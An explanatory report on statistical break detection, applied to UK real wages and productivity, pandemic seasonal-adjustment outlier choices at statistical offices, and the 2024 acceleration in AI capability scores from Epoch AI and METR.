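Both measures show the acceleration, though it is a little smaller for earnings. The noise is as large as the growth, and between 1914 and 1945 it was several times larger. Most of the extra noise comes from the two world wars and their aftermath, including a jump of about 14% in real wages in 1940.

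Castle and Hendry knew these averages in 2008 and described 1946 as a major social break, but their models had no term for a lasting shift. Their 2013 update, *Semi-automatic Non-linear Model Selection*, explained wage growth by output per worker, unemployment and inflation, and searched for disturbances with impulse indicators only. One version kept impulses for 1940, 1944, 1945 and 1977. The postwar shift of 1.1 points is only about half a sigma, so an indicator for any single postwar year would have a t-statistic of roughly 0.5, and an impulse search could hardly have found the shift. Castle and Hendry later wrote that they had not noticed the shifts until they searched with step indicators.

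### The view from 1960

Real wage growth averaged 1.4% a year between 1945 and 1960, double the earlier average. But wages had also grown by 1.2% a year between 1864 and 1879 without a lasting change in the growth rate.

By a rough calculation, the fifteen postwar years could settle little. Outside the wars, the noise in annual growth was about 2 percentage points, so a fifteen-year average has a standard error of about 0.5. If the pace had still been 0.7%, chance would have produced an average of 1.4% or more about one time in eleven. If it had already been 1.8%, chance would have produced 1.4% or less about one time in five. Even an economist who knew that the pace was either 0.7% or 1.8% would have got odds of only about 2 to 1 for the faster one.

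Castle and Hendry also ran the step search on the data up to 1960. It found a shift of 1.1% starting in 1944, close to the right size and date. They point out that this could have been the end of a wartime effect rather than the start of lasting faster growth. The war had badly disturbed real wages, and a few years of catching up would have raised average growth in the same way.

It is surprising that the search found anything, because a plain comparison of growth before and after 1945, using data to 1960, has a t-statistic of only about 1.3, and the 0.5% level requires about 2.9. The war years probably explain the result. A step search marks a spike such as 1940 with one step up and one step down, which need not cancel. Both steps are highly significant because the spike is so large, so the mean after the spike can differ from the mean before it without the search testing that difference.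 An analyst who finds a lasting shift next to a large outlier should give the outlier its own impulse and then test the shift separately.

Conclusive evidence would have taken decades to accumulate. With noise of 2 points and a full shift of 1.1 points, a test at the known date would need about 41 years of data, until the mid-1980s, to have an even chance of significance at the 0.5% level. At the 5% level it would need about 15 years, but would produce many more false alarms.

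Evidence from outside the wage series was better. Castle and Hendry note that around 1946 the government nationalised many basic industries, founded the National Health Service, and improved state education, unemployment insurance and pensions. It also committed itself to keeping unemployment low, and the rate averaged an unprecedented 1.5% between 1946 and 1966. An economist in 1960 knew nearly all of this and could reasonably have raised the prior odds of a new regime. There was still reason for caution, because British output had fallen by around 10% in both 1919 and 1920, after the First World War.

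The economist could have made a forecast without deciding whether the regime had changed, by carrying on the recent growth rate of 1.4% a year. This would have predicted that real wages would grow by a factor of 1.9 from 1960 to 2004, while the old pace of 0.7% would have predicted a factor of 1.4. The postwar figures imply that growth averaged about 1.9% a year over that period, which multiplied real wages by about 2.3. Both forecasts would therefore have been too low, but the one based on recent growth by much less.

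### Nine bends in the wage level

A lasting rise in growth shows up as a bend in the level, so Castle and Hendry also ran TIS, the search over trend indicators, on the level of real wages. They kept an overall trend in the model and set the significance level at 0.1%. At that significance level, about one search in seven would keep at least one indicator by chance in a series with well-behaved noise and no breaks. Their search kept nine.

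Several of the bends cover only short periods. Some trace the jump between 1939 and 1940, which changed the level of wages in one year but not their pace of growth. Others mark a flattening from 1973 to 1981, after which growth resumed, and another flattening at the end of the sample. Counting every bend as a regime change would give nine in a century and a half. The step search on growth gave a much simpler result, in which the average pace roughly doubled once.

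Castle and Hendry chose the strict significance level because real wages drift, and they expected the residuals to depend on their own past. A stricter significance level reduces the number of spurious bends in a drifting series but doesn't bring the false-alarm rate back to 0.1%. With noise of 2 points a year, chance alone typically moves the wage level by about 6% over ten years. On a chart, that looks like a change in growth of 0.6 points a year, more than half the size of the actual postwar shift.

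It helps to convert each bend in the wage series into a growth rate and ask how long that rate lasted. This test has limits, though. By 1981 the flattening after 1973 had lasted eight years, and an economist at the time could have taken it for the end of the postwar regime.

### Wages after the financial crisis

The faster postwar growth eventually ended, at least for a while. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2023), in *The historical role of energy in UK inflation and productivity*, extended the data to 2021 and repeated the step search at the stricter 0.1% level. They again found that real-wage growth doubled after the war, from 0.8% to 1.7% a year. Productivity growth, measured as output per worker, rose from 1.2% to 1.7%, but at a different date, so productivity alone doesn't account for the faster wage growth. They suggest that more women entering skilled work may partly explain it, but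 they did not test this.

Castle and colleagues' full wage model, estimated on data from 1862 to 2015, allows for productivity, unemployment and inflation. It also contains a step that lowers wage growth by 1.7 points a year after 2012, nearly twice the 0.9 points gained after the war. They say that none of the model's economic variables explains this drop. The new regime had lasted three years when the sample ended.

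The published t-statistic for that step, about 8.5, overstates the evidence. The final equation has no constant, so the step also serves as the constant for 1942 to 2012. Its t-statistic therefore measures how far growth in those years was from zero, after allowing for the other variables, and not how far growth fell afterwards. By the usual formula, a fall of 1.7 points observed for three years, with a residual standard deviation of 1.1 points, has a t-statistic of about 2.7. That may be too low, because some version of the step passed the 0.1% test earlier in the search, while the constant was still in the model.

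Later data are more convincing. The researchers had settled on the model before 2016, and it predicted wage growth well in each of the next six years, including during the pandemic. They write that the 2012 step was essential to this accuracy. But the predictions used each year's actual productivity, unemployment and inflation, so they tested the wage equation, not the ability to forecast the economy.

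This shift was easier to find than the one in 1945 because it was larger than the apparent gain in 1960 and the explanatory variables had removed about half the noise. Modelling what is already understood about a series is often an easier way to shorten the wait before a shift can be detected than collecting more years of data.

The same history also shows the risk of declaring a relationship stable. The column on wages and productivity, which used data to 2011, reported that a single relationship had held for 150 years, including through the recession after the 2008 crisis. The later model places a break in 2012, the year after those data end.

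### A slowdown that forecasters kept expecting to end

British productivity also stalled after 2008. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *Is the UK Productivity Slowdown Unprecedented?*, estimated its trend with a smoothing filter instead of indicators. By 2018, productivity was 19.7% below its pre-crisis path, nearly twice the worst shortfall they found ten years into any earlier downturn in 250 years.

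Despite the size of the gap, it is hard to say whether this was a lasting change of pace. For productivity, the 2023 study used trend indicators and allowed for capital per worker and energy use. The trend in its model changes in 2006 and again in 2010, with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. On the printed figures, the underlying long-run trend is 1.7% a year until 2006, 0.3% until 2010 and 1.7% again afterwards. In this report's terms, a four-year slowdown that leaves productivity permanently below its earlier path is a one-off setback, not a regime change. Any slow growth after 2010 would have to come from capital, energy or short-run adjustment.

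Castle and colleagues instead attribute the slowdown mostly to the 2010 trend shift. That shift's coefficient has a t-statistic of only about 2.4, compared with about 3.7 for 2006. The classification depends on this weaker shift, because if it were a false positive, the trend would not have recovered and the slowdown would be a lasting change in the growth rate. Nielsen and Qian's step search on quarterly output per hour found lower growth from 2008, but with a borderline t-statistic.

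The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the British government's official economic forecasts, still had to forecast productivity. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) compared its productivity forecasts since 2010 with what happened. The forecasts for up to five years ahead were persistently well above the outcome, as if the old trend were about to return. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) also describes its successive forecasts as too optimistic.

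Such errors repeat because a typical forecasting model pulls every forecast back towards an estimated mean or trend. After an unexpected fall, each new forecast starts from the lower level and rises towards the old path, which no longer applies. The errors all have the same sign, and they do not shrink until someone changes the model's trend. Even small errors matter in Britain because the government's borrowing rules depend on five-year forecasts, so a modest revision can force a change in taxes or spending.

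Castle and colleagues propose a forecast that takes its average growth from the previous two years instead of the long-run past. On data before the pandemic, it was substantially more accurate than the OBR's from about five quarters ahead. With data up to 2025, the two were similarly accurate up to about ten quarters ahead, beyond which the OBR's errors grew much faster. The method uses no indicators and does not test for a break, so a forecaster can use it without knowing whether the slowdown is permanent. However, a one-off very bad year would lower the forecast until that year dropped out of the two-year average.

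## The first pandemic months in official statistics

In spring 2020, the offices that publish seasonally adjusted figures had to decide before their next release whether the slowdown was permanent, a decision that forecasters can avoid. Because of the pandemic, the newest observation was also the largest surprise in many of their series.

Seasonal adjustment subtracts changes that recur at the same time every year. American employers normally add about 800,000 jobs in April, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) subtracts roughly that many before reporting whether employment rose or fell. Its program estimates the normal April change from ten years of data. In April 2020 the raw count fell by almost 20 million. Averaging this fall in with the other Aprils would make job losses look normal for the month, and the adjusted figures for all the other Aprils would be too high.

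Analysts label an observation as an outlier so that the program estimates the seasonal pattern without the disturbance. The fall still appears in the seasonally adjusted figure. But the analyst has to specify the shape of the disturbance.

### Three labels for a surprise

The labels go back to work by Fox in 1972 and Tsay in the 1980s, which Chen and Liu built into a single procedure. An additive outlier has the shape of an impulse indicator and a level shift that of a step indicator, while a temporary change starts at full size and then fades. One formula covers all three:

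effect after k periods = size · δ^k

The effect disappears at once when δ = 0 (an additive outlier) and never fades when δ = 1 (a level shift). At Chen and Liu's recommended δ of 0.7, a fall of 20 million jobs shrinks to 14 million after one month and 9.8 million after two.

In a level series, an additive outlier corresponds to an anomaly and a level shift to a one-off breakthrough. A temporary change differs from a temporary surge because its effect fades, while a series keeps what it gained in a surge. None of the three labels describes a lasting change in how fast the series grows or falls.

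The software tests one date at a time. It fits a model without outliers, calculates a t-statistic for each type of outlier at each date, and picks the largest. If that exceeds a cut-off of about 3, the software subtracts that outlier's effect and searches again. When it finds no more outliers, it puts all those it has found into one regression and deletes any that no longer pass the cut-off.

Indicator saturation starts with a whole block of indicators in the model, which helps when several outliers hide one another. Suppose 20 values have a sigma of 1, and three scattered values in the first half are 6 too low. When the software tests one of the three on its own, the other two raise the estimate of sigma to about 2.1 and lower the t-statistic to about 2.5, so the search may stop without finding any of them. A split-half impulse search compares all three with the ten clean values in the second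 half, and each gets a t-statistic of about 5.7. Chen and Liu also consider an estimate of sigma based on the median, which three bad values hardly affect.

The older method labels level shifts less reliably than outliers. Chen and Liu simulated series of 100 observations in which each value carried over 60% of the previous one, with a 3-sigma event at observation 40. With a cut-off of 3, the procedure correctly labelled and dated 64% of additive outliers but only 22% of level shifts. An undetected shift makes a series look more persistent than it is, which probably explains many of the failures.

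### What the offices decided

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, issued its *Guidance on Time Series Treatment in the Context of the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020) on 26 March, before most offices had any data for the month. It recommended treating the first crisis observation at least as an additive outlier. From the next period on, offices were to compare the three labels and replace the initial label if another fitted better.

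Eurostat noted in its guidance that an additive outlier assumes the underlying trend is unaffected, so an office that expected a lasting effect could enter a level shift immediately. This exception is sensible because, at the last date in the series, only outside information can favour one label over another. Eurostat also warned that the eventual shape of the effect might be more complicated than any of the three outlier types, and that adjusted figures might need large revisions for many quarters.

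The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) followed a similar rule for its household survey, the source of the unemployment rate. On 8 May, its *Frequently asked questions* (2020) reported significant outliers in the vast majority of the survey's series for April. Staff had added outlier terms by hand and would review the models at the end of the year. Each month, according to Monsell's *Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS* (2021), analysts added an additive outlier for the latest month and kept it if the absolute value of its t-statistic exceeded 2.

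A cut-off of 2 is loose enough to flag about seven of the 163 adjusted series in a round by chance. But a false flag does little harm, because the program only ignores one month when it estimates the seasonal pattern. The year-end review searched each series again with all three labels, and most of the level shifts and temporary changes it found were in the early months of the pandemic. In early 2021 BLS raised the cut-off to 3.32 to avoid flagging too many months as the economy reopened.

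The agency's labels varied by programme. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Challenges of Seasonal Adjustment during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the programme for state and local unemployment used level shifts over several months. In 2020, BLS did not need a label for the consumer price index, because it had fixed the index's seasonal factors at the start of the year.

BLS also had to switch the affected household series from multiplicative to additive seasonal factors. Most household series had used multiplicative factors, which assume that seasonal swings grow in proportion to the level. If unemployment were normally 5% lower in April, a multiplicative factor would add about 0.4 million at the March 2020 level of 7.2 million unemployed people, but 1.2 million at the April level of 23.1 million. Additive factors stay the same size when the level jumps.

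The provisional treatment did little harm to the headline unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revisions to seasonally adjusted national household survey labor force series* (2021) shows that the rate moved by 0.1 percentage points in three of the eleven months reviewed, including April 2020, which went from 14.7% to 14.8%.

### American payrolls under two sets of labels

The count of jobs on company payrolls was much more sensitive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first announced a loss of 20.5 million for April 2020. In its review at the end of 2021, it ran the seasonal adjustment once with additive outliers only and once with all outlier types. The BLS paper *The challenges of seasonal adjustment for the Current Employment Statistics survey* gives the results, shown here in thousands of jobs gained or lost in the month.

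| Month | Raw count | Published before the review | Additive outliers only | All outlier types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 1,062 | 219 | 639 | 288 |
| March 2020 | −1,016 | −1,683 | −1,119 | −1,498 |
| April 2020 | −19,699 | −20,679 | −19,090 | −20,493 |
| April 2021 | 1,050 | 269 | 1,719 | 263 |

The choice of labels changes the April 2020 loss by 1.4 million jobs, about 7%. The effect on April 2021 is far more serious, because using only additive outliers produces an apparent gain of 1.7 million jobs, more than six times the gain with all types. Part of the collapse had entered the seasonal pattern, so the program estimated that payrolls normally fall by more than 600,000 in April. This made other months look too weak, such as October 2021, when the gain is 290,000 with additive outliers only and 677,000 with all types.

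Additive outliers can protect the seasonal pattern if analysts use enough of them. Liberty Street Economics' *Reasonable Seasonals?* (2021) reran the payroll adjustment with an additive outlier for every month from March 2020, which essentially projects the seasonal factors from earlier data. In the BLS comparison, some months of the slump were probably not extreme enough to be flagged individually, and their effects distorted the seasonal factors. A single level shift or temporary change can cover such months even when none of them would be flagged alone.

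Models with all outlier types fitted better than models with only additive outliers for 68% of the series that count all employees. For average hourly earnings, which the pandemic disrupted less, models with only additive outliers fitted better for 66% of series. BLS used whichever model fitted better for each series.

### Joint searches when the trend and the seasons drift

Marczak and Proietti studied whether indicator saturation works on series whose level, slope and seasonal pattern all drift. The Department of Labor has used similar models since March 2024 to adjust its weekly count of jobless claims.

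The simulations used 1,000 monthly series of 144 observations for each setting. Each series contained an event seven times as large as the model's typical one-month forecast error, and the search ran in two blocks at a significance level of 1/144. The table shows how often the search found the event at different positions in the series.

| Position of the event | Outlier, impulse search | Level shift, whole block of steps judged at once | Level shift, weakest step deleted each time |
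|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 99.9% | 89% | 91% |
| Three quarters through | 91% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% through | 67% | 64% | 97% |
| 95% through | 42% | 44% | 97% |

An event this large should be easy to find anywhere in the sample. The search probably does poorly near the end because it uses the first half as the baseline for the second, and that baseline becomes less relevant to later dates if the trend drifts. Deleting steps one by one brings nearby observations back into the comparison, which would explain the last column. Another of their results would also explain it, since splitting the indicators into four blocks raised detection of the mid-sample shift from 89% to 100% even without deletion.

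They also put the event in the final month and then added data month by month. The step search with deletion detected a level shift immediately in 86% of series, and by the following month in 98.5%. The 86% is the rate of detecting any change, whether a level shift or an outlier, because a step that begins in the last month is the same variable as an impulse. The impulse search detected an outlier of the same size immediately in only 35% of series, and still missed it in 44% after eleven more months.

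When the level rose for about 14 months and then fell back, the impulse search captured less than 1% of the episode. In some positions it marked ordinary months on either side as unusually low. The step search with deletion found both ends of the episode more than 90% of the time.

In the data on European industrial production, the step search with deletion would have detected the 2008 drop in France, Germany and the United Kingdom as soon as the November figure was included, and in Italy with the December figure. For Spain, the fifth country, it needed data up to June 2009 to find the shift, which it dated to October 2008. The official programs, which test one date at a time, also found a level shift in late 2008 in all five countries when run on the full series.

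Early detection improved the forecasts. Marczak and Proietti made forecasts from each month between September 2008 and August 2009. Twelve months ahead, the typical error for Germany was 33.9 index points without indicators and 12.2 with the step search. For the United Kingdom it fell from 13.6 to 6.8, but for Spain only from 27.0 to 26.2. Without a step, the model probably treated the sudden drop as a steeper downward slope and extended it.

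### Testing "outlier until shown otherwise"

The American payroll figures allow a rough test of the first label. The table compares the share of the February-to-April 2020 job loss that remained in later months with the share expected under each label. It uses the figures published before the 2021 review.

| Months after April 2020 | Additive outlier | Temporary change (δ = 0.7) | Level shift | Actual |
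|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 70% | 100% | 87% |
| 2 | 0% | 49% | 100% | 66% |
| 4 | 0% | 24% | 100% | 51% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% | 100% | 45% |

Taken literally, the additive outlier implied that all the jobs would return in May, a forecast that was wrong by 19.5 million. The level-shift forecast was wrong by only 2.8 million. By December the additive-outlier forecast was slightly closer, with an error of 10.0 million against 12.3 million for the level shift. Payrolls regained their February 2020 level in 2022, so the level shift was the better label only for the first months.

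The rule works well for its intended task. It keeps a freak month out of the seasonal pattern, and the adjusted figure still shows the whole fall. New Zealand's statistical office gave the same reason for using additive outliers in the June 2020 quarter. According to Scoop's *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*, the untreated data would have caused large and undesirable revisions to earlier figures.

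The rule misleads people who use the estimated trend or forecast from it. Treating the fall as an additive outlier assigns all of it to the irregular component, so the trend line continues as if nothing had happened. Each new month below that line then looks like another outlier. In a companion paper on forecasting, Chen and Liu (1993) argue for combining statistical forecasts with judgement because an outlier's type is uncertain near the end of a series.

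The damage the rule does therefore depends on when the office reviews the label. Eurostat wanted a comparison starting in the next period, and one more month of payroll data was enough to rule out a pure outlier. BLS waited until the end of the year to reconsider its household series, which was acceptable for seasonal adjustment but would have been far too late for a forecast.

Switching too early to a label that implies a lasting change is also a mistake. *COVID19 and Seasonal Adjustment*, a note comparing adjustment methods, described the rise in weekly US jobless claims as structural. By 2022 claims were back near their pre-pandemic level.

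The rule is hardest to apply when the seasonal pattern itself changes. Using step searches, Marczak and Proietti found that industrial production in Italy and Spain stepped up every August from 2009 and back down every September, as if the usual August shutdown had become shorter or less complete. An office that labelled each August as an outlier would never update its seasonal pattern. It should label a single unusual August as an outlier, but re-estimate the pattern after three in a row that deviate in the same direction.

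## The 2024 speed-up in AI capability scores

A statistical office gets a new observation every month or quarter, but people who track AI have to wait for the next strong model. The speed-up they have studied most closely seems to have begun in 2024, though the analysis that dated it used data up to December 2025. Two measures of AI capability show this speed-up.

### What the two measures count

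Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are useful for only a short time. Weak models all score near zero, and before long strong models all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined about 40 benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI maintains as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical model comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

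expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope · (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, a coding test with a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on the puzzles of ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

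METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures capability by giving AI agents software tasks and estimating how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve to the agents' successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Analysts take the logarithm of the horizon so that doubling at regular intervals appears as a straight line. When the index was new, according to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

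### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI refitted the index on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, including some older ones it had added. It then kept only the 17 models that had set a new record and fitted them with two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

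A second slope always reduces the errors, even when the true path is straight, so Epoch AI compared the two fits with information criteria. These add a penalty for each estimated coefficient:

AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of coefficients. The model with the lower value is preferred. The single line has two coefficients and the broken line has four, because the break date counts as one. The AIC was 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the broken line, and the BIC was 50.4 and 47.0, respectively. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times. The broken line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

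Both criteria amount to a cut-off for the t-statistic of the change in slope. With 17 points, the broken line has the lower AIC when that statistic exceeds about 1.9 and the lower BIC when it exceeds about 2.35. A rough calculation from the published scores gives 3.2 for the bend of April 2024. A test at the 1% level would require about 3.0, so a trend indicator starting at that date would narrowly pass.

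These cut-offs suit a date named in advance, but the best of many dates is more likely to exceed them by chance. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures the research judgement of AI systems against that of human experts, corrects for this. It fits separate lines before and after each model's release date, takes the largest F-statistic (a measure of how much the split improves the fit), and uses resampling to estimate how often a search over dates would produce a value that large by chance. For one of its series, the largest F was 7.2. With eight or more models, that would pass a 5% test at a date fixed beforehand, but the p-value after allowing for the search was 0.12, and the study kept the single line.

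The index probably also drifts somewhat, so Nunes and colleagues' warning about spurious breaks applies here too, and none of these criteria accounts for that risk.

### Eight curves and four metrics

Epoch AI had compared the broken line only with a single straight line, not a smooth curve. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, widened the comparison to eight curves.

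| Curve | Form | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | a jump, then a new constant pace |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a single break, chosen by BIC | at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | rises by the same amount every year |
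| Power law | a + b·(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | rises steadily |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(c·t) | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 − t) | becomes infinite at date t0 |

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

The study fitted the curves to four metrics: the capabilities index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index built from several mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML alone. Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by carrying the last record forward and the other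 by interpolating between records. Interpolation prevents a run of frequent releases from looking like faster progress, one of the problems with record series.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI tested how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the capabilities index, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on everything released later. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. It had decided beforehand to use the average error over the following six months as its main measure. An extra coefficient does not automatically improve a curve's results in this test, because a curve that follows noise will predict badly.

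Three of the four metrics had accelerated, and splitting the models into reasoning models and others predicted them best. Reasoning models' scores made a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as those of the other models. The conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data. The split uses the interrupted time series formula from the start of the report, with "is a reasoning model" in place of "comes after date T".

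Two features of the study weaken the case for the split over its rivals. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any single metric, and they imply quite different futures. The split continues at a constant pace, for example, while the hyperbola rises to infinity. Epoch AI also devised the split after reasoning models were known to have done well, so its good predictions for 2024 and early 2025 partly reflect hindsight.

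WeirdML scores did not accelerate, and a single line predicted them best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. Mathematics and programming dominate the three metrics that did accelerate. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes them natural targets for training, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

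### What a search with several breaks might find

Epoch AI's piecewise fit allows at most one break, and only in the middle 80% of the period. It has no term for an outlier, so an unusually good model affects both fitted lines. It also chooses between whole curves, whereas indicator saturation tests every possible bend and keeps all that pass.

No published study appears to have run a saturation search on AI scores. This might matter, because a rough calculation on Epoch AI's 17 records adds a second bend at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

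| Fit | Pace in points a year | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 10.9 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Bend in April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Bends in March 2023 and April 2024 | about 14, then 1.4, then 16 | about 40 | about 45 |

The third fit is the best on both criteria. On this reading, progress was fast until GPT-4, almost stopped for a year, and then resumed in 2024 at about its earlier pace. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. A one-off breakthrough that competitors needed a year to match would produce the same pattern in a record series.

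The evidence for the lull is weak, though. The pace before GPT-4 depends mostly on four records set between December 2021 and March 2022, and the index measures such old models poorly, with an interval of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. The March 2023 bend has a t-statistic of about 2.6, so a search at the 1% level would drop it and give Epoch AI's result. A search at 1/T, which is 6% for 17 points, would keep it. Including it raises the t-statistic of the April 2024 bend from 3.2 to about 4.3, so the data support the later bend whether or not the earlier one is included.

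Time horizons suggest both a lull and a real gain in pace. In METR's original estimates, the horizon doubled about every 5.7 months between the largest version of GPT-2, in 2019, and GPT-4. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and its April 2024 successor had a horizon of only 6.6 minutes. From then until November 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every 3.6 months.

### A scale without natural units

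The size of the speed-up depends on the scale. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others can turn any rising record series into a straight line, which would remove the April 2024 bend. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this holds only if the logistic curve describes every benchmark correctly. If scores on newer benchmarks rise with ability in some other way, the formula may make steady progress look like accelerating progress.

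Measured progress can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, making progress appear about a quarter faster. This was mainly because the tasks were different, although the new estimates also covered fewer models. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in the time horizons was not much larger, at 40%.

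There is also some evidence that one number describes recent models less well than it described older ones. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) measured how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single general factor explains. The share was 92% for models released between 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024 on. In the later group, a second factor seemed to separate tests of long chains of reasoning, such as MATH and GPQA, from tests of mostly broad recall. If benchmark designers were adding reasoning tests just as developers were training models for them, the change in tests caused part of the bend in the scores. However, the later group contained only four models, too few to confirm a second factor.

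Converting points into doublings shows how closely the two measures agree. A pace of 8.3 points a year is one doubling about every seven months, and 15.5 points a year is one about every four months. This agreement doesn't settle the question, because both measures move from easier tasks to harder ones as models improve, so they could share a distortion.

This objection is weaker against the jump than against the change of pace, because the jump doesn't depend on the size of a point. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning, came out ten weeks later and scored 137.6, and the two models' 90% intervals do not overlap. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order will still put o1 ahead. WeirdML, the one metric without a speed-up, is a single test, so its index didn't require joining easy and hard benchmarks.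 The lack of a speed-up there is consistent with a distortion in the scale, but equally consistent with Epoch AI's explanation about training.

### A break five months before the first reasoning model

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it should have started in September 2024, when o1-preview came out. Epoch AI's best estimate of the start is five months earlier, and its 90% interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before that release.

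Part of the gap comes from the method. Epoch AI forced the two lines to meet, so its fit cannot contain a jump. If scores actually jumped in September and then rose faster, the best joined lines must steepen before the jump to get high enough afterwards. The two separate lines that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show how far the date can move. When o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. The April bend falls between that crossing and the jump, roughly where joined lines would have to put it.

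The rest of the gap is harder to dismiss, because models without reasoning also improved faster. Their best score rose 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then 10 points by GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI's straight line for these models rises 6 points a year. The record scores lie above it at the start, below it for the next five models and above it for the last four, which is the pattern of errors a straight line leaves when the trend bends upward. So progress had probably sped up before September 2024.

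Epoch AI warns that the label "reasoning" is imprecise. Over the same few months, developers also began to use more computing power for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct solutions. An analyst who credits the speed-up to written-out reasoning alone overlooks these other possible causes.

### Reinforcement learning and the risk of a surge

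The faster pace could still be temporary. Most of the computing power for a large model used to go into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning used much less, so expanding it took relatively little extra computing power. If it uses a tenth as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 80%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by five and a half. Any progress that came from this expansion should then slow down.

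By this argument, the expansion should have run out quickly. In its notes on the time-horizon data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, took about 10% as much computing power as pre-training. A slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4 three months later implied that the two took equal amounts for that model.

The index has not slowed since then. The record rose by 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 a year, and by 12.5 points from GPT-5 to June 2026, or 14.9 a year. This is evidence against a surge that ended when reinforcement learning caught up with pre-training. It is weaker evidence against a longer surge, since other developers may have reached that point later than xAI, and total spending on computing power was also growing.

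*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) made a more specific prediction of a slowdown. Its model is the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying models and one for reasoning. The first passed its steepest point in November 2024. The second was due to pass its steepest point on 6 June 2026, after which capabilities would level off. The forecast was expected to diverge from METR's exponential trend from early July 2026. The paper judged its curves by how well they fitted existing data, a much easier test than Epoch AI's predictions. An S-curve looks almost straight around its steepest point, so small errors in the data can move the predicted plateau a long way.

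### The pace up to September 2026

Two years after the first reasoning models, Epoch AI refitted its lines to scores as of 1 September 2026. The 13 reasoning models that had set records lay close to a straight line rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the models without reasoning. By June 2026 the record was about 18 points above what the old line projected. The initial jump accounts for a little under 5 of those points and the faster pace for the rest. In terms of the four readings, this is a one-off breakthrough plus a change of pace, and the change of pace now matters far more.

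The line also passed a small test on new data. It predicted 165.8 for mid-September, with a 90% interval from 162.5 to 171.5, and Epoch AI then scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. This score shows no sign of a plateau, although the line's forecast and the S-curve model's had only ten weeks to separate. METR's time horizon can no longer serve as a second check, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

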